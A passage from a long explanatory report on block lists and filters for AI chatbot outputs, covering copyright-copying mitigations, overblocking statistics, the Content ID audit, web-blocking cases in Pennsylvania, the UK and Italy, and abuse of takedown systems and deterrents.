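| Gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| KL minimisation | 61.4% | 16.9 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

No method did well on everything. Three of the unlearning methods reduced copying most but damaged the model's knowledge and conversation. R-CAD roughly halved the model's speed. Its score for facts looks perfect only because R-CAD was normally off during the questions. When it retrieved the relevant article, the score fell to 5.7. MemFree did little harm, but it was barely better than no protection, largely because near copies got past it.

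The system instruction's results varied across models, although it looks like a good compromise in this table. When the news text was in the prompt, the instruction had a win rate of 59.1% on the small Llama model, compared with 45.7% for MemFree. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the instruction fell to 28.4% and MemFree rose to 62.8%. On Google's Gemma 2, the instruction barely helped. Even where it worked well on average, models still copied some long passages.

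CoTaEval also measured how sequence length affects MemFree, again with the news text in the prompt. Lengthening the sequences from 6 to 24 tokens cut the win rate from 63.0% to 43.0% and raised the score for facts from 47.3 to 53.9, which equals the score with no protection.

A win rate compares methods with one another. It doesn't measure how often a model copies, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee safety. The study covered only copied text, not faces, characters or false accusations, and didn't test how well the methods would work with a much larger list.

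### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods keep more of the model's usefulness while stopping more copying. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, concentrated on the longest copied passage, since one long quotation can start a lawsuit even if the average answer is harmless. Their system, BloomScrub, works on a finished answer:

1. A Bloom filter looks for sequences of 25 characters from the listed works and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations.
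2. If a quotation is too long, a language model rewrites the answer to remove it.
3. The filter checks the new version, and the cycle repeats up to a set limit.
4. If a long quotation remains, the system can refuse to answer.

On one set of news articles, BloomScrub cut the longest match with the original from 542 characters to 54. MemFree reduced it to 73 and R-CAD to 291, while a system instruction made no difference. The model's score on factual questions barely changed with BloomScrub (47.8 compared with 47.9). BloomScrub needs no access to the model's internal scores, so a company that rents its model from another developer could use it. However, the user has to wait for the check and any rewriting, and the guarantee covers only long exact quotations from listed works.

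He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, did without a block list. They paired a large model with a small "safe" one, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the software blends the two models' predictions:

**blended probability ∝ (safe model)^w × (large model)^(1 − w)**

The weight w rises when the large model's predictions differ too much from the safe model's, which often happens when the large model is reproducing a text that the safe model wasn't trained on. The developer sets a budget for the total difference over an answer. Passages where the two models differ little leave more of the budget for later, while a prompt that looks like the opening of a memorised novel uses some of it up before the answer begins.

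He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. Their demanding target was to remove at least 75% of the difference in copying between the large model and the safe one. Anchored Decoding reached it with all six pairs, R-CAD with four and MemFree with one. In the one pair where all three methods succeeded, 53% of the factual claims in Anchored Decoding's biographies were correct, compared with 37% for each of the others. Anchored Decoding slowed the large model by a factor of about 1.1, and R-CAD slowed it by a factor of 2.

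System instructions never reached the target, but He and colleagues used models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so this is weak evidence about chatbots.

Unlike an opt-out list, Anchored Decoding could protect an illustrator or novelist who has never heard of a registry, at least against copying of text. But because it doesn't work from entries, it can't carry out a particular one. The false accusation in Quennington's case is not a memorised passage, and the small model might also invent a false accusation.

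The outlook for unlearning has changed less. In 2025, Bogen and colleagues presented a version of their paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and still doubted that unlearning would ever deliver full legal compliance.

### GitHub Copilot's filter

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, has run a matching filter in a commercial product since June 2022. The product, Copilot, suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes the filter as an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks.

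Copilot compares each suggestion, together with the surrounding code, against an index of all public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. If the user has chosen blocking, Copilot cuts short or discards any suggestion that matches. GitHub (2023) put the time available for the check at 10 to 20 milliseconds. Fewer than 1% of suggestions match, and most of those appear in empty or nearly empty files, where Copilot has little of the programmer's own code to work from.

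GitHub automatically indexes every public repository on its site, so programmers don't have to register their code. But Copilot's user or their employer decides whether to block matches, and the person who wrote the original code has no say. According to GitHub's documentation, the index leaves out private repositories and code stored elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so new code may go unprotected for a while and deleted code may still cause matches.

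Since 2023, users have also been able to allow matching code and see where it came from and which licence applies. This milder alternative to blocking is possible because many licences permit reuse with credit. However, it is often hard to identify the right person to credit. GitHub found that matching code often appeared in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences.

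Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's blocking option in 2022 and found that reworded code got through easily. Copilot sometimes produced near copies even when nobody was trying to evade the filter.

The option also doesn't cover every Copilot product. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced that the agent, which completes programming tasks on its own in the background, does not support blocking. Even if a company has chosen to block matching code, the agent will use it and highlight it in a log, so the company has to read the log to find out.

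## Measuring how much lawful output a valid entry blocks

There was a good reason to block Brian Hood's name, but the block also hid the fact that he had exposed a bribery scandal. An operator can reduce such overblocking by narrowing the entry or improving the filter, but it has to delete a false entry.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a chatbot produces a billion outputs a day, and one in 100,000 contains something on the block list. The filter catches 95% of those and wrongly stops one in 10,000 of the others.

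| | Outputs per day | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches an entry | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Innocent | 999,990,000 | 99,999 | 999,890,001 |
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 109,499 | 999,890,501 |

The filter lets 99.99% of innocent outputs through, yet 99,999 of its 109,499 blocks, or about 91%, are wrong because innocent outputs far outnumber real matches. Even if the filter caught every real match, about 91% of its blocks would still be wrong. For half the blocks to be right, it could wrongly block only about one innocent output in 105,000, and for 99% to be right, only about one in ten million.

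The number of entries matters too. Suppose each entry wrongly matches just one innocent output in a billion, and the list has a million entries. If the errors are independent, the share of innocent outputs that the list stops is:

**1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%**

Suppose a model produces a billion innocent outputs a day and each entry wrongly blocks one of them. Each entry would look almost perfect on its own, but a list of a million entries would block about a million innocent outputs a day, or 0.1%. Ten million entries would block about 1%, and 100 million would block 9.5%. Lists with millions of entries are plausible, since the publishers suing Anthropic claim rights in millions of songs. To keep the total at 0.1% while the list grows tenfold, the operator has to cut the average entry's wrongful blocks to a tenth. The operator therefore needs a limit for the whole list as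 well as a standard for each entry.

The independence assumption ignores overlap between entries. Ten entries for different recordings of one song will mostly match the same lawful outputs, so the true total may be well below 0.1%. But the errors will then repeatedly affect the same people. A music teacher might have several answers blocked each week while most users have none blocked.

The calculation also gives every entry the same error rate. In practice, one careless entry that wrongly matched one output in 1,000 would block as many answers as the other million entries combined. Error rates change over time, too. An entry for an obscure name may block few lawful answers at first, then many more if someone else with that name wins an election.

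### An audit of Content ID

YouTube's Content ID offers evidence from a real system. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, uploaded music whose legal status they already knew and recorded which claims it attracted. They prepared 15,740 videos with a blank screen and a soundtrack, and kept them private so that nobody else could watch them. Their draft, hosted by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses three samples:

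- 4,000 clips of commercial recordings from Spotify, each 30 seconds long. All were in copyright, so a perfect system would have claimed every one.
- 790 recordings of classical works from 1521 to 1921. The compositions were out of copyright, and the recordings had Creative Commons licences, which YouTube's policies exclude from Content ID claims. A perfect system would have claimed none.
- Recordings of 630 compositions by 22 composers, mostly from the early twentieth century. All the compositions were still in copyright in the EU, but only some were in the United States.

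Content ID claimed 2,186 of the commercial clips and identified the right work in 97.9% of those cases. It also made 417 claims on the free classical recordings, identifying the right composition in 92.6% of them but consistently naming the wrong recording. For example, it might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as another artist's recording from 2010. The researchers could see only the titles and names attached to each claim, so they could not distinguish a mislabelled reference file from a matching error.

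The decisions about what to claim were much worse. Content ID missed 45.35% of the protected clips and claimed 45.44% of the recordings it should have left alone. Some misses might have been technical, so the researchers adjusted for the share of music that similar software can recognise when it has a reference file, which they estimated at 90% to 99.7%. The adjusted rates were 40.5% to 46.3% for under-enforcement and 42.2% to 46.8% for over-enforcement.

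Under-enforcement mostly affected independent labels. Content ID claimed about 94% of recordings from the three major labels and 57% of those from other labels. For a track of average popularity, the figures were 90% and 58%. Popularity affected the claim rate much more for independent labels, so their obscure tracks had the least protection. Arnórsson and colleagues can't tell how many small labels wanted to use the system and how many chose not to.

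The 45.44% figure combines overblocking with false entries, but the types of claim roughly separate the two. Of the 417 claims on the classical recordings, 295 relied on a match with another recording. If that recording was genuine, the entry was valid but matched somebody else's performance. The other 122 claims asserted rights in the compositions, which nobody owned, so the entries shouldn't have covered those compositions. Some of these entries may have been fraudulent.

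The third sample tested whether claims were limited to countries where the composition was still in copyright. Shostakovich's First Symphony is out of copyright in the United States, while his Fifth is not, and the EU protects both until 2045. Of the claims on compositions out of copyright in the United States, 49.1% applied there anyway, compared with 62.0% of claims on compositions still in copyright there. Among works by the same composer, the difference shrank to between six and nine percentage points. Rights holders apparently set the countries for a whole composer or catalogue. A block list would have the same problem if registrants filled in the country field once for everything they owned.

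Only 11 of the 417 claims on the free classical recordings blocked a video. In nearly all the others, the claimant took the video's advertising revenue instead, an option that a model's block list doesn't have.

The audit didn't test fair use, so it can't measure how often Content ID blocks lawful quotation. The Engelberg Center (2020), at New York University's law school, reports one example. Content ID blocked its video of a conference debate about how to prove that one song infringes another, because of a song discussed in the debate. The filter identified the song correctly and the music company owned it, but the software couldn't detect that the song was being used to teach law.

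### Three cases of blocking on the web

In 2002, Pennsylvania passed a law requiring internet providers to block child sexual abuse images after a notice from the state's attorney general. The civil-liberties groups that challenged the law in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (District Court, E.D. Pennsylvania, 2004) did not argue that any targeted page was lawful.

The overblocking came from how providers carried out the notices. Some blocked a site's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, which also blocked every other site on that machine. Others blocked a domain name and every page under it. Blocking only the exact page would have avoided this, but no provider could do that across its whole network.

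The court found that the notices it examined had blocked about 1,190,000 innocent sites, not counting more than 500,000 at a Spanish hosting service. Both sides accepted that these figures were only rough approximations. Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Using technology to prevent the distribution of child pornography* (2015) puts the number of targets at fewer than 400, or about 3,000 innocent sites blocked per target.

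Laura Blain ran websites for a community centre and a school in rural Pennsylvania. In July 2003, both became unreachable for customers of her internet provider, Epix. She and her web host ran tests for five days before she called Epix, which found that it had blocked an address her sites shared with at least 15,574 others. No one had warned her, and the school had to buy hosting elsewhere.

The blocks also stayed in place after they were no longer needed. The attorney general's office checked after 30 days whether a block still worked, but never checked whether the illegal material was still there. By the time of the trial, 45 of the targeted sites no longer existed. The court struck down the law.

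#### The Wikipedia page

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British body that lists web pages containing child sexual abuse images so that internet providers can block them. On December 4, 2008, it received a report about Wikipedia's article on a 1976 Scorpions album whose original cover showed a naked child. By the next day, six British providers were filtering Wikipedia, according to EDRi's *Wikipedia filtered by UK ISPs for cover album picture* (2008).

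This block was far more precise than Pennsylvania's because the list could target individual pages. It covered the article and a page for the image. But Sue Gardner, who ran the Wikimedia Foundation, complained in IT Pro's *ISPs censor Wikipedia over child porn pic* (2008) that the block also removed a neutral, encyclopaedic discussion of the picture.

It also had the unplanned effect of preventing many British users from editing anything on Wikipedia. The providers sent Wikipedia traffic through proxies, shared machines that picked out the listed pages. Wikipedia's *Administrators' noticeboard/2008 IWF action* explains that this made users appear to come from a small number of IP addresses. Wikipedia relies on those addresses to stop vandals, and it could no longer tell vandals from other people. The providers involved served an estimated 95% of the country's residential internet users.

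The IWF removed the entry on December 9, even though its appeal had confirmed that the image was potentially illegal, according to MarkJ's *Internet Watch Foundation U-Turns on Wikipedia Block* (2008). It did so because the picture was old and widely available, according to York's *IWF Removes Wikipedia Blacklisting in UK* (2008). The IWF admitted in IT Pro's *IWF does u-turn on Wikipedia 'porn' blacklist* (2008) that "on this occasion our efforts have had the opposite effect".

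*Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban*, an editorial from Out-Law, a law firm's news service, called the reversal a mistake. Someone who agrees that the image belonged on the list can still object to the damage to editing. Anyone checking only the list would have found two blocked pages and missed that damage, because the proxies caused it.

#### Piracy Shield

Italy's Piracy Shield has run since early 2024 and was built mainly to stop illegal streams of live football. Copyright holders submit IP addresses and domain names through a platform belonging to AGCOM, the communications regulator. Internet providers must block them within 30 minutes, and neither AGCOM nor the providers check a request first.

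The system had its first serious accident within a month. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, describes how a block on one IP address belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies, made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. In October 2024, a copyright holder submitted a Google address that Google Drive depends on. Drive was down for several hours, and some users still had trouble the next day.

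That month Italy amended the law to allow blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for illegal activity, but didn't define the word. An address serving one high-traffic pirate stream and 50 low-traffic local businesses might qualify. The amendment also let owners ask for a block to be lifted, but AGCOM doesn't publish the list, so many may not know they need to ask.

Sommese and colleagues worked from a leaked copy of the list, which they checked against two lookup websites. By June 4, 2025, it contained 10,918 IP addresses and more than 42,000 domain names. Of the IP addresses, 98.6% were still blocked, although pirates often rent addresses that later pass to somebody else. According to Piracy Monitor's *Italy*, the study found that the blocking had harmed more than 500 confirmed websites with no connection to streaming, and thousands over time. These are minimum figures because the researchers'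 scans couldn't detect every site.

By October 6, 2026, the list had grown to over 121,000 domain blocks and more than 20,000 IP address blocks, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026).

Supporters think the system works. Pekic (2026), in *Italy*, reports an industry survey in which 37% of Italians said they had pirated in 2025, lower than in either of the previous two years. About 70% of adults thought tools like Piracy Shield were effective. The survey can't separate the effect of blocking from that of fines and publicity. TorrentFreak's *'10K Pirate Sites Blocked in 60 Days'* reports that the head of Italy's top football league argued in 2024 that people had exaggerated the Cloudflare incident.

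AGCOM itself is divided. In June 2026 one of its commissioners, Elisa Giomi, disputed the idea that the platform makes no mistakes. She had also cast the only vote against a €14 million fine on Cloudflare, according to Everyeye.it's *Non è vero che non sbaglia*. Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM* reported that an administrative court upheld the fine in July.

In a talk about the study, Sommese noted that AGCOM cites the large number of blocks as a sign of effectiveness. But wrong blocks raise that number as much as right ones. In the first calculation above, the operator could report 109,499 blocks a day, and 91% of them would be mistakes.

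### Why overblocking is hard to see in a model

Blain could at least see that her websites had disappeared. An expert in the Pennsylvania case could open a blocked site through one provider but not another, which proved that the second provider was responsible. A chatbot's user has no comparable test and can't easily tell whether a refusal came from an entry, the model's training, or a fault. Asking again may produce a different answer because the model chooses its words partly at random.

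Filters such as MemFree and BloomScrub, which change an answer instead of stopping it, leave even less evidence. The user receives a fluent reply with a quotation missing or a fact changed, and may never suspect a filter. People discovered the names that stopped ChatGPT because that filter showed an error message.

Investigators can usually inspect a blocked web page later, but a model's suppressed answer may never have been generated in full, and whatever was generated is lost unless the operator saves it. Only the operator can reliably run the same prompt with the filter on and off, using the same random choices.

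Complaints are therefore a poor measure of overblocking. YouTube tells uploaders about Content ID claims and lets them file disputes, yet they disputed only 0.51% of claims in 2025. Some of the undisputed claims must have been wrong, given how many free recordings the audit found under claim. Chatbot users know less about what was blocked and have less at stake in any one answer, so they will probably complain even more rarely.

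### Testing an entry before and after adding it

An operator can test for overblocking before an entry takes effect by writing prompts that come close to the entry but should still get an answer. The table gives examples for Dervla Quennington, the invented engineer a chatbot falsely described as struck off, and for a song whose lyrics are on the list.

| Test | Quennington's entry | A song's entry |
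|---|---|---|
| Namesakes | Ask about the Canadian cellist with the same name | Ask about another song with the same title |
| True facts | Ask what she told the bridge inquiry | Ask who wrote the song and when |
| News | Ask for a summary of reports on the collapse | Ask about a court case over the song |
| Quotation | Ask why the accusation against her is false | Ask for a review that quotes two lines |
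| Parody | Ask for a comic sketch about bridge inquiries | Ask for new lyrics that mock the song |
| User's own text | Ask for a translation of her letter denying the accusation | Ask for corrections to an essay that quotes the chorus |

The quotation test is especially useful for accusations, because a good denial often has to repeat the false claim. CoTaEval's questions about facts in listed articles were a similar kind of test. Parody is harder to score, since lawyers may disagree about whether an answer is lawful. A reviewer should decide the expected result before running the test, and mark doubtful cases as disputed instead of counting them as successes.

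The operator should run every prompt with the entry off and then on, to avoid blaming the entry for the model's ordinary refusals. It should also repeat each prompt. If an entry wrongly blocks 10% of answers to a prompt, ten attempts have a 35% chance of missing the problem, while 30 attempts have only a 4% chance. The test set also needs prompts that the entry ought to block, because without them an entry that never matches anything would pass the test.

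To find errors that happen once in a billion outputs, which invented prompts can't reveal, the operator can run the entry on real traffic and record matches without blocking them. If it checks n innocent outputs and finds no false match, it can be 95% confident that the true false-match rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion therefore takes about three billion outputs, or three days of traffic in the example above. Software can check every output, so people need to read only the matches.

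The harmful output continues during a silent trial, so an urgent entry may have to take effect immediately, and a narrower or wider version could go through the trial afterwards. Reviewers would also read real conversations. Removing names would protect users' privacy but make mistakes about namesakes impossible to spot.

Once the entry is live, the operator can save a small random sample of blocked or altered answers in their original form and have people judge them. A sample of 400 would measure an error rate of 91% to within about three percentage points. A random sample from the whole list may miss rarely used entries, so the operator should also sample from each group of entries. The operator should check a sudden rise in matches for one entry straight away, since someone else with the same name may be in the news.

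The operator should repeat the prompts whenever it changes the model or the filter, and when an entry comes up for renewal. It should also test the complete product, including web search and file uploads, because typed questions alone would not have revealed that a name in a picture could stop ChatGPT.

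## Detecting and deterring false entries

Tests for overblocking measure how an entry affects other people's answers, but they can't detect a registrant's lie or an automated claim filed against the wrong target. Takedown systems have dealt with both problems for years, and the documented cases suggest who might misuse a block list and what could stop them.

### Money, rivals and bad press

Jose Teran and Webster Batista set up a company, MediaMuv, to steal music royalties. *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023) reports that they claimed to own more than 50,000 songs through YouTube's Content ID and received about $23.4 million. Both men pleaded guilty, and a federal judge sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46. YouTube had never admitted MediaMuv to Content ID. According to TorrentFreak's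 *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*, the company worked through a trusted intermediary that already had access. The court later ordered the pair to pay $3.3 million in restitution, about a seventh of what they took, as TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* reports. They also forfeited property.

Registrants earn nothing from a block list, so this fraud would work only if the developer shared revenue with owners, as OpenAI proposed for characters in Sora. A registrant could still demand money to withdraw an entry.

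Some people use false claims to hurt competitors. In November 2023 Google sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, who appeared to be connected with websites selling printed T-shirts. According to Google's *Complaint* (2023), they used at least 65 accounts to send fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, mostly those of rival shops, and Google suspected that their notices against another half a million were also false. They posed as companies and people including Amazon, Taylor Swift and the Los Angeles Lakers. In one notice they claimed to represent Elon Musk and objected to a shirt that read "Pharmacy Technician". They also invented a company and gave its headquarters as a family home in Albuquerque, whose owner had never heard of the company.

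In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the defendants, who never appeared in court, to stop sending false notices and never to open another Google account. Google's complaint had also demanded damages, but it stopped seeking money after the men failed to respond, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*.

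Hiding criticism is the motive that carries over most directly to a chatbot. Shreya Tewari, a research fellow at Lumen, a Harvard-based archive of takedown notices, found nearly 34,000 notices that seemed to use the same trick. The sender copies a news article, posts the copy with an earlier date, complains that the real article infringes it, and then deletes the copy. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) recounts that just 30 senders were responsible and that they targeted 550 domains, mostly news sites. The articles generally concerned corruption, sexual harassment or other misconduct, and repeatedly involved the same individuals.

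The practice has continued. Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, reports that backdated copies were used several times in 2023 against Byline Times, a British investigative site, over its reporting about Russia. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, describes a seemingly coordinated series of false claims against Maltese journalists who covered a corrupt hospital privatisation. Press Gazette became a target in 2026, after it investigated companies that buy news brands and exploit their search rankings. Google removed the article from its search results after a copyright complaint, and also removed a follow-up by Search Engine Land. Press Gazette noted on March 31 that its own article was back in the results.

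Requiring a court order doesn't prevent all false entries, because people forge court orders too. Volokh examined 700 court orders submitted to Google over four years and found nearly 200 of them highly suspect, according to Harvard Law School.

### Careless automation

Many bad notices involve no dishonesty. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) studied 108,331,663 removal requests that Lumen received over six months in 2013, nearly all addressed to Google's web search. They drew a random sample of 1,826 and had law students compare each complaint with the material it targeted.

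The study found that 28.4% of the requests were questionable. Some didn't properly identify the work or the supposed copy, and about one in fourteen raised a possible fair use defence. One in 25 targeted something that plainly wasn't the work, which implies about 4.5 million such requests in six months. For instance, a British music trade body trying to remove a song by the singer Usher reported the film *House of Usher* instead. Other senders' software kept reporting websites that had already shut down.

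Every request in the sample appeared to be automated, and members of Google's programme for trusted senders submitted more than 95% of them. A registrant who had a good record when admitted can evidently still go on to use inaccurate software.

People also made many mistakes without software. In a separate sample of 1,732 removal requests to Google's image search, most of the senders were individuals and small businesses, and 70.2% of the requests raised serious questions about their validity. One person sent more than half of the requests, and all of hers were probably invalid. Without them, the figure was 36.8%.

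The sample of 1,826 requests has a margin of error of about two percentage points. A critic writing on a University of Akron blog objected that this was a tiny share of 108 million requests, but a random sample's precision depends almost entirely on its own size. The critic also objected that the results described only one search engine, which is fair, and Urban and colleagues say much the same. A "questionable" complaint isn't necessarily false, and many of these might have succeeded in court. But the true rate of questionable complaints may be higher, because in 26% of cases the reviewers could no longer see the targeted material and gave the sender the benefit of the doubt. Google helped to fund the work, but Urban and colleagues state that it had no say in the methods or results.

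The study can't predict the error rate of a model's block list, because adding an entry would require different evidence than a takedown request does. But it gives good reason for caution about letting registrants upload entries in bulk. A false entry could block far more than a mismatched takedown request, which removes one search result. For example, an entry that confused the singer Usher with the House of Usher might stop a chatbot from discussing Edgar Allan Poe.

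### Why a block list may attract more abuse

A businessman who wants to hide a scandal using copyright notices has to target each article separately, and each publisher may notice and object. An article that Google removes from its results usually remains on the publisher's site. A single broad entry on a chatbot's block list could stop the chatbot from telling any user about the scandal, even one who asks it to read the original article. Nobody would notify the publisher, because nothing would have been removed from its site.

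Dishonest people could exploit a filter that works as ChatGPT's name filter did, but it is only an inference that they will. There appears to be no documented case of an outsider using deceit to get a false entry onto an AI model's block list. The David Mayer entry was a mistake by OpenAI's own tool. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because developers keep their lists secret and a successful liar would have no reason to reveal the lie.

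Lists of forbidden outputs may attract less abuse than DMCA takedowns. A host has a legal incentive to act on a DMCA notice quickly, whereas OpenAI may refuse a privacy request. A narrow entry like Quennington's, which blocks only one false accusation, is of little use to someone trying to hide a true one. And if one chatbot is blocked from answering, its competitors will still answer. A registry shared by all the major developers would remove that safeguard, so adding an entry to it should require better evidence than any single company requires.

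### Catching a false entry

YouTube sorts abusers into impersonators, reputation managers, competitors and backdaters. The cases above suggest several checks that an operator could make before or soon after accepting an entry:

- **Look up the dates independently.** A web archive may show when a page first appeared. The archive won't have every page, but a supposed original from 2019 that nobody recorded until last week deserves a question.
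- **Save the evidence and revisit it.** Backdaters delete their copies once they have sent the complaint. An operator that checks the link again a month later will catch some of them.
- **Contact whoever issued the document.** The reviewer should find the court's or professional body's contact details independently, because a forger will supply a helpful telephone number.
- **Compare registrants with one another.** Google linked 65 accounts to two men. Shared payment details or contact addresses can connect requests that look unrelated, though AI has made it easy to give each one different wording.
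- **Search for the registrant in the news.** If an entry would hide criticism of the person requesting it, a second reviewer should read the file.

YouTube's staff flag suspicious Content ID reference files and ask the partner to review them. If the partner doesn't reply about a file, YouTube removes it and releases every claim based on it. A block list could likewise drop an entry when its registrant doesn't answer a reasonable question about it.

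### Legal penalties for lying

Section 512(f) of the DMCA makes a person who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something is infringing liable for the resulting damage, including legal costs. The best-known case under it began in 2007, when Universal had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song. In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* (2015), a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a notice. But an owner who sincerely believes the use is unlawful is not liable, even if the belief is unreasonable.

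The law professor Eric Goldman (2025) recalls in *Copyright Battles Over City Council Videos* that he expected senders of takedown notices to avoid liability by saying they had considered fair use. A 2026 Massachusetts ruling is largely consistent with that expectation. Channel 781, run by volunteer journalists in Waltham, had posted short clips from recordings of council meetings. Days before a local election in 2023, the public-access station that made the recordings sent notices against 15 of the videos, and YouTube temporarily disabled the whole channel.

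The station's employee had read about fair use, watched a short video on it, and left alone some clips he thought might qualify. He had ignored several relevant facts, such as how little of each recording the journalists used. The court still found that he had acted in good faith, and said the law doesn't require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis". EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026) announced an appeal. EFF represents the journalists, so its description of the evidence is not neutral, but Goldman's *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* is also critical and calls the station a "censorship proxy for the local government".

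People who sue over copyright takedown notices do sometimes win. The law firm Finnegan describes a case in which Automattic and a blogger sued the press officer of a group called Straight Pride for using a copyright notice to remove a post that quoted the group's statement. The court awarded them about $25,000, mostly for legal fees, after the defendant failed to appear.

Section 512(f) would do little to deter false entries in a block list. It covers only false claims about copyright, so it would not apply to a politician who lied to get an accurate accusation blocked as defamation. It compensates only the alleged infringer, the copyright owner and the service provider. A user who never received an answer is none of these, so the developer would be the only likely claimant.

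#### Suspension under EU law

Article 23 of the DSA requires online platforms to stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones, for a reasonable period and after a warning. The platform must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of the total they made up, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the sender intended. It must also explain its policy in its terms and conditions.

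Article 23's rule against frequent false notices works well against a careless company whose software reports the wrong films, because the company wants to keep using the system. It does little to deter someone who needs only one false entry, since one is not "frequently", and the first entry may have achieved its purpose before a second triggers a warning. Article 23 also doesn't bind ChatGPT as the Commission has classified it, although OpenAI could write the same rule into its own terms.

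#### The NO FAKES penalty

Under the NO FAKES Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate, the sender of a knowingly false notice would owe $25,000 or the actual damage plus certain legal costs, whichever was greater. The right holder, the person who uploaded the material or the online service could claim the money. A victim would therefore not have to prove a large loss, which is often difficult when the harm is that a video was unavailable for two weeks.

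Under the bill, sending a notice without considering in good faith whether the material is, say, a parody would count as a knowing misrepresentation. On paper, that is stronger than section 512(f), but a court might still accept a short and badly reasoned review as good faith, as the Massachusetts court did. A false counter-notice would carry the same penalty, which could frighten an amateur video-maker more than a film studio. The penalty would rarely apply to a chatbot's block list, because the bill's notices mostly don't cover such lists.

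### What a $25,000 penalty is worth

Suppose that a businessman would gain $100,000 from hiding a scandal, and that a false entry has an even chance of getting past the reviewer. If courts impose the $25,000 penalty on one false notice in a hundred, his expected result is:

**(0.5 × $100,000) − (0.01 × $25,000) = $50,000 − $250 = $49,750**

If one false notice in a hundred leads to a $25,000 penalty, the penalty costs the sender $250 on average, which he would hardly notice. At that rate, the penalty would have to be $5 million to cancel out a $50,000 gain. Even if punishment were certain, a $25,000 penalty would leave him $25,000 ahead. The one-in-a-hundred rate is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often false notices lead to a penalty, but Google's decision to stop seeking money from the T-shirt sellers gives little reason to think the real rate is higher.

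The penalty looks much more serious to someone who lies in bulk. Tewari's 30 senders averaged more than 1,100 notices each, so one lawsuit covering all of a typical sender's notices at $25,000 apiece would have come to about $28 million, enough to ruin the sender. But the businessman needs only one good entry in a model's block list, and a single $25,000 penalty would be a modest business expense for him.

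Better checking reduces the expected gain from a false entry more than a moderately larger fine does. If reviewers caught 95% of false entries instead of half, that gain would fall from $50,000 to $5,000 before any penalty. The submitter might still try, since he would lose little by failing, but most attempts would fail.

### Identity checks, deposits, expiry dates and loss of access

Operators can impose these measures without waiting for a court. The table gives a judgement of how each would probably have affected the three kinds of fraud.

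| Measure | MediaMuv's royalty claims | The T-shirt notices | Backdated articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Little effect: a real company lied about what it owned | Strong: the senders posed as other people | Mixed: it exposes invented companies but not a real client with a false claim |
| Deposit | Negligible beside $23.4 million | Strong, because of the volume | Weak against a wealthy client |
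| Expiry date | Useful if renewal means proving ownership again | Limits the damage, but rivals lose sales meanwhile | Useful against permanent concealment |
| Loss of access | Strong if the intermediary is also at risk | Weak: the senders opened new accounts | Weak unless the operator can link the accounts |

Identity checks deal with the crudest abuse. Google's form accepted a typed name as a signature, and Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) criticizes Google for acting on notices from companies that don't exist. But a passport only proves who somebody is, so a disgraced executive can easily pass the check. The checks also burden honest people. A woman hiding from a violent former partner may want her address blocked but have good reason not to send an AI company more documents about herself. The operator could let a lawyer or victims' charity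 vouch for her.

A deposit, refunded if the request proves honest, would discourage bulk requests. At $5 for each address, the T-shirt sellers would have had to put up $585,000 to target 117,000 pages. But $5 would not deter the businessman with a scandal, and a deposit large enough to worry him would shut out Hood and most other private people. An operator could reasonably exempt a person's first few requests about themselves and require deposits for bulk submissions. It should keep the money only when it finds dishonesty, since otherwise it would profit from rejecting people.

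Expiry dates make a successful lie less valuable and force the liar to go through another review, possibly after more evidence has come out. They help little when the motive is short-lived. Someone trying to hide an accusation until an election or the sale of a company may need only a few weeks, so operators should review entries about candidates and pending deals much sooner than the usual year.

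Losing access matters most to registrants who depend on it. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools, yet its open form still attracts many false ownership claims because a new account is free. A music distributor with thousands of honest clients has far more to lose. If intermediaries risked their own access for passing on false claims, the one that let MediaMuv in would have had a strong reason to ask how a new company came to own 50,000 songs.

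## Telling affected people and hearing appeals

Even careful reviewers will approve some bad entries, and someone then has to notice and object. A chatbot's answer has no uploader to send a counter-notice, so the operator of a block list has to decide who else may object and how they will learn that there is something to object to.

### Who loses from a bad entry

Suppose a landlord convicted of fraud uses a forged court order to get his name onto a chatbot's block list. Several people lose something:

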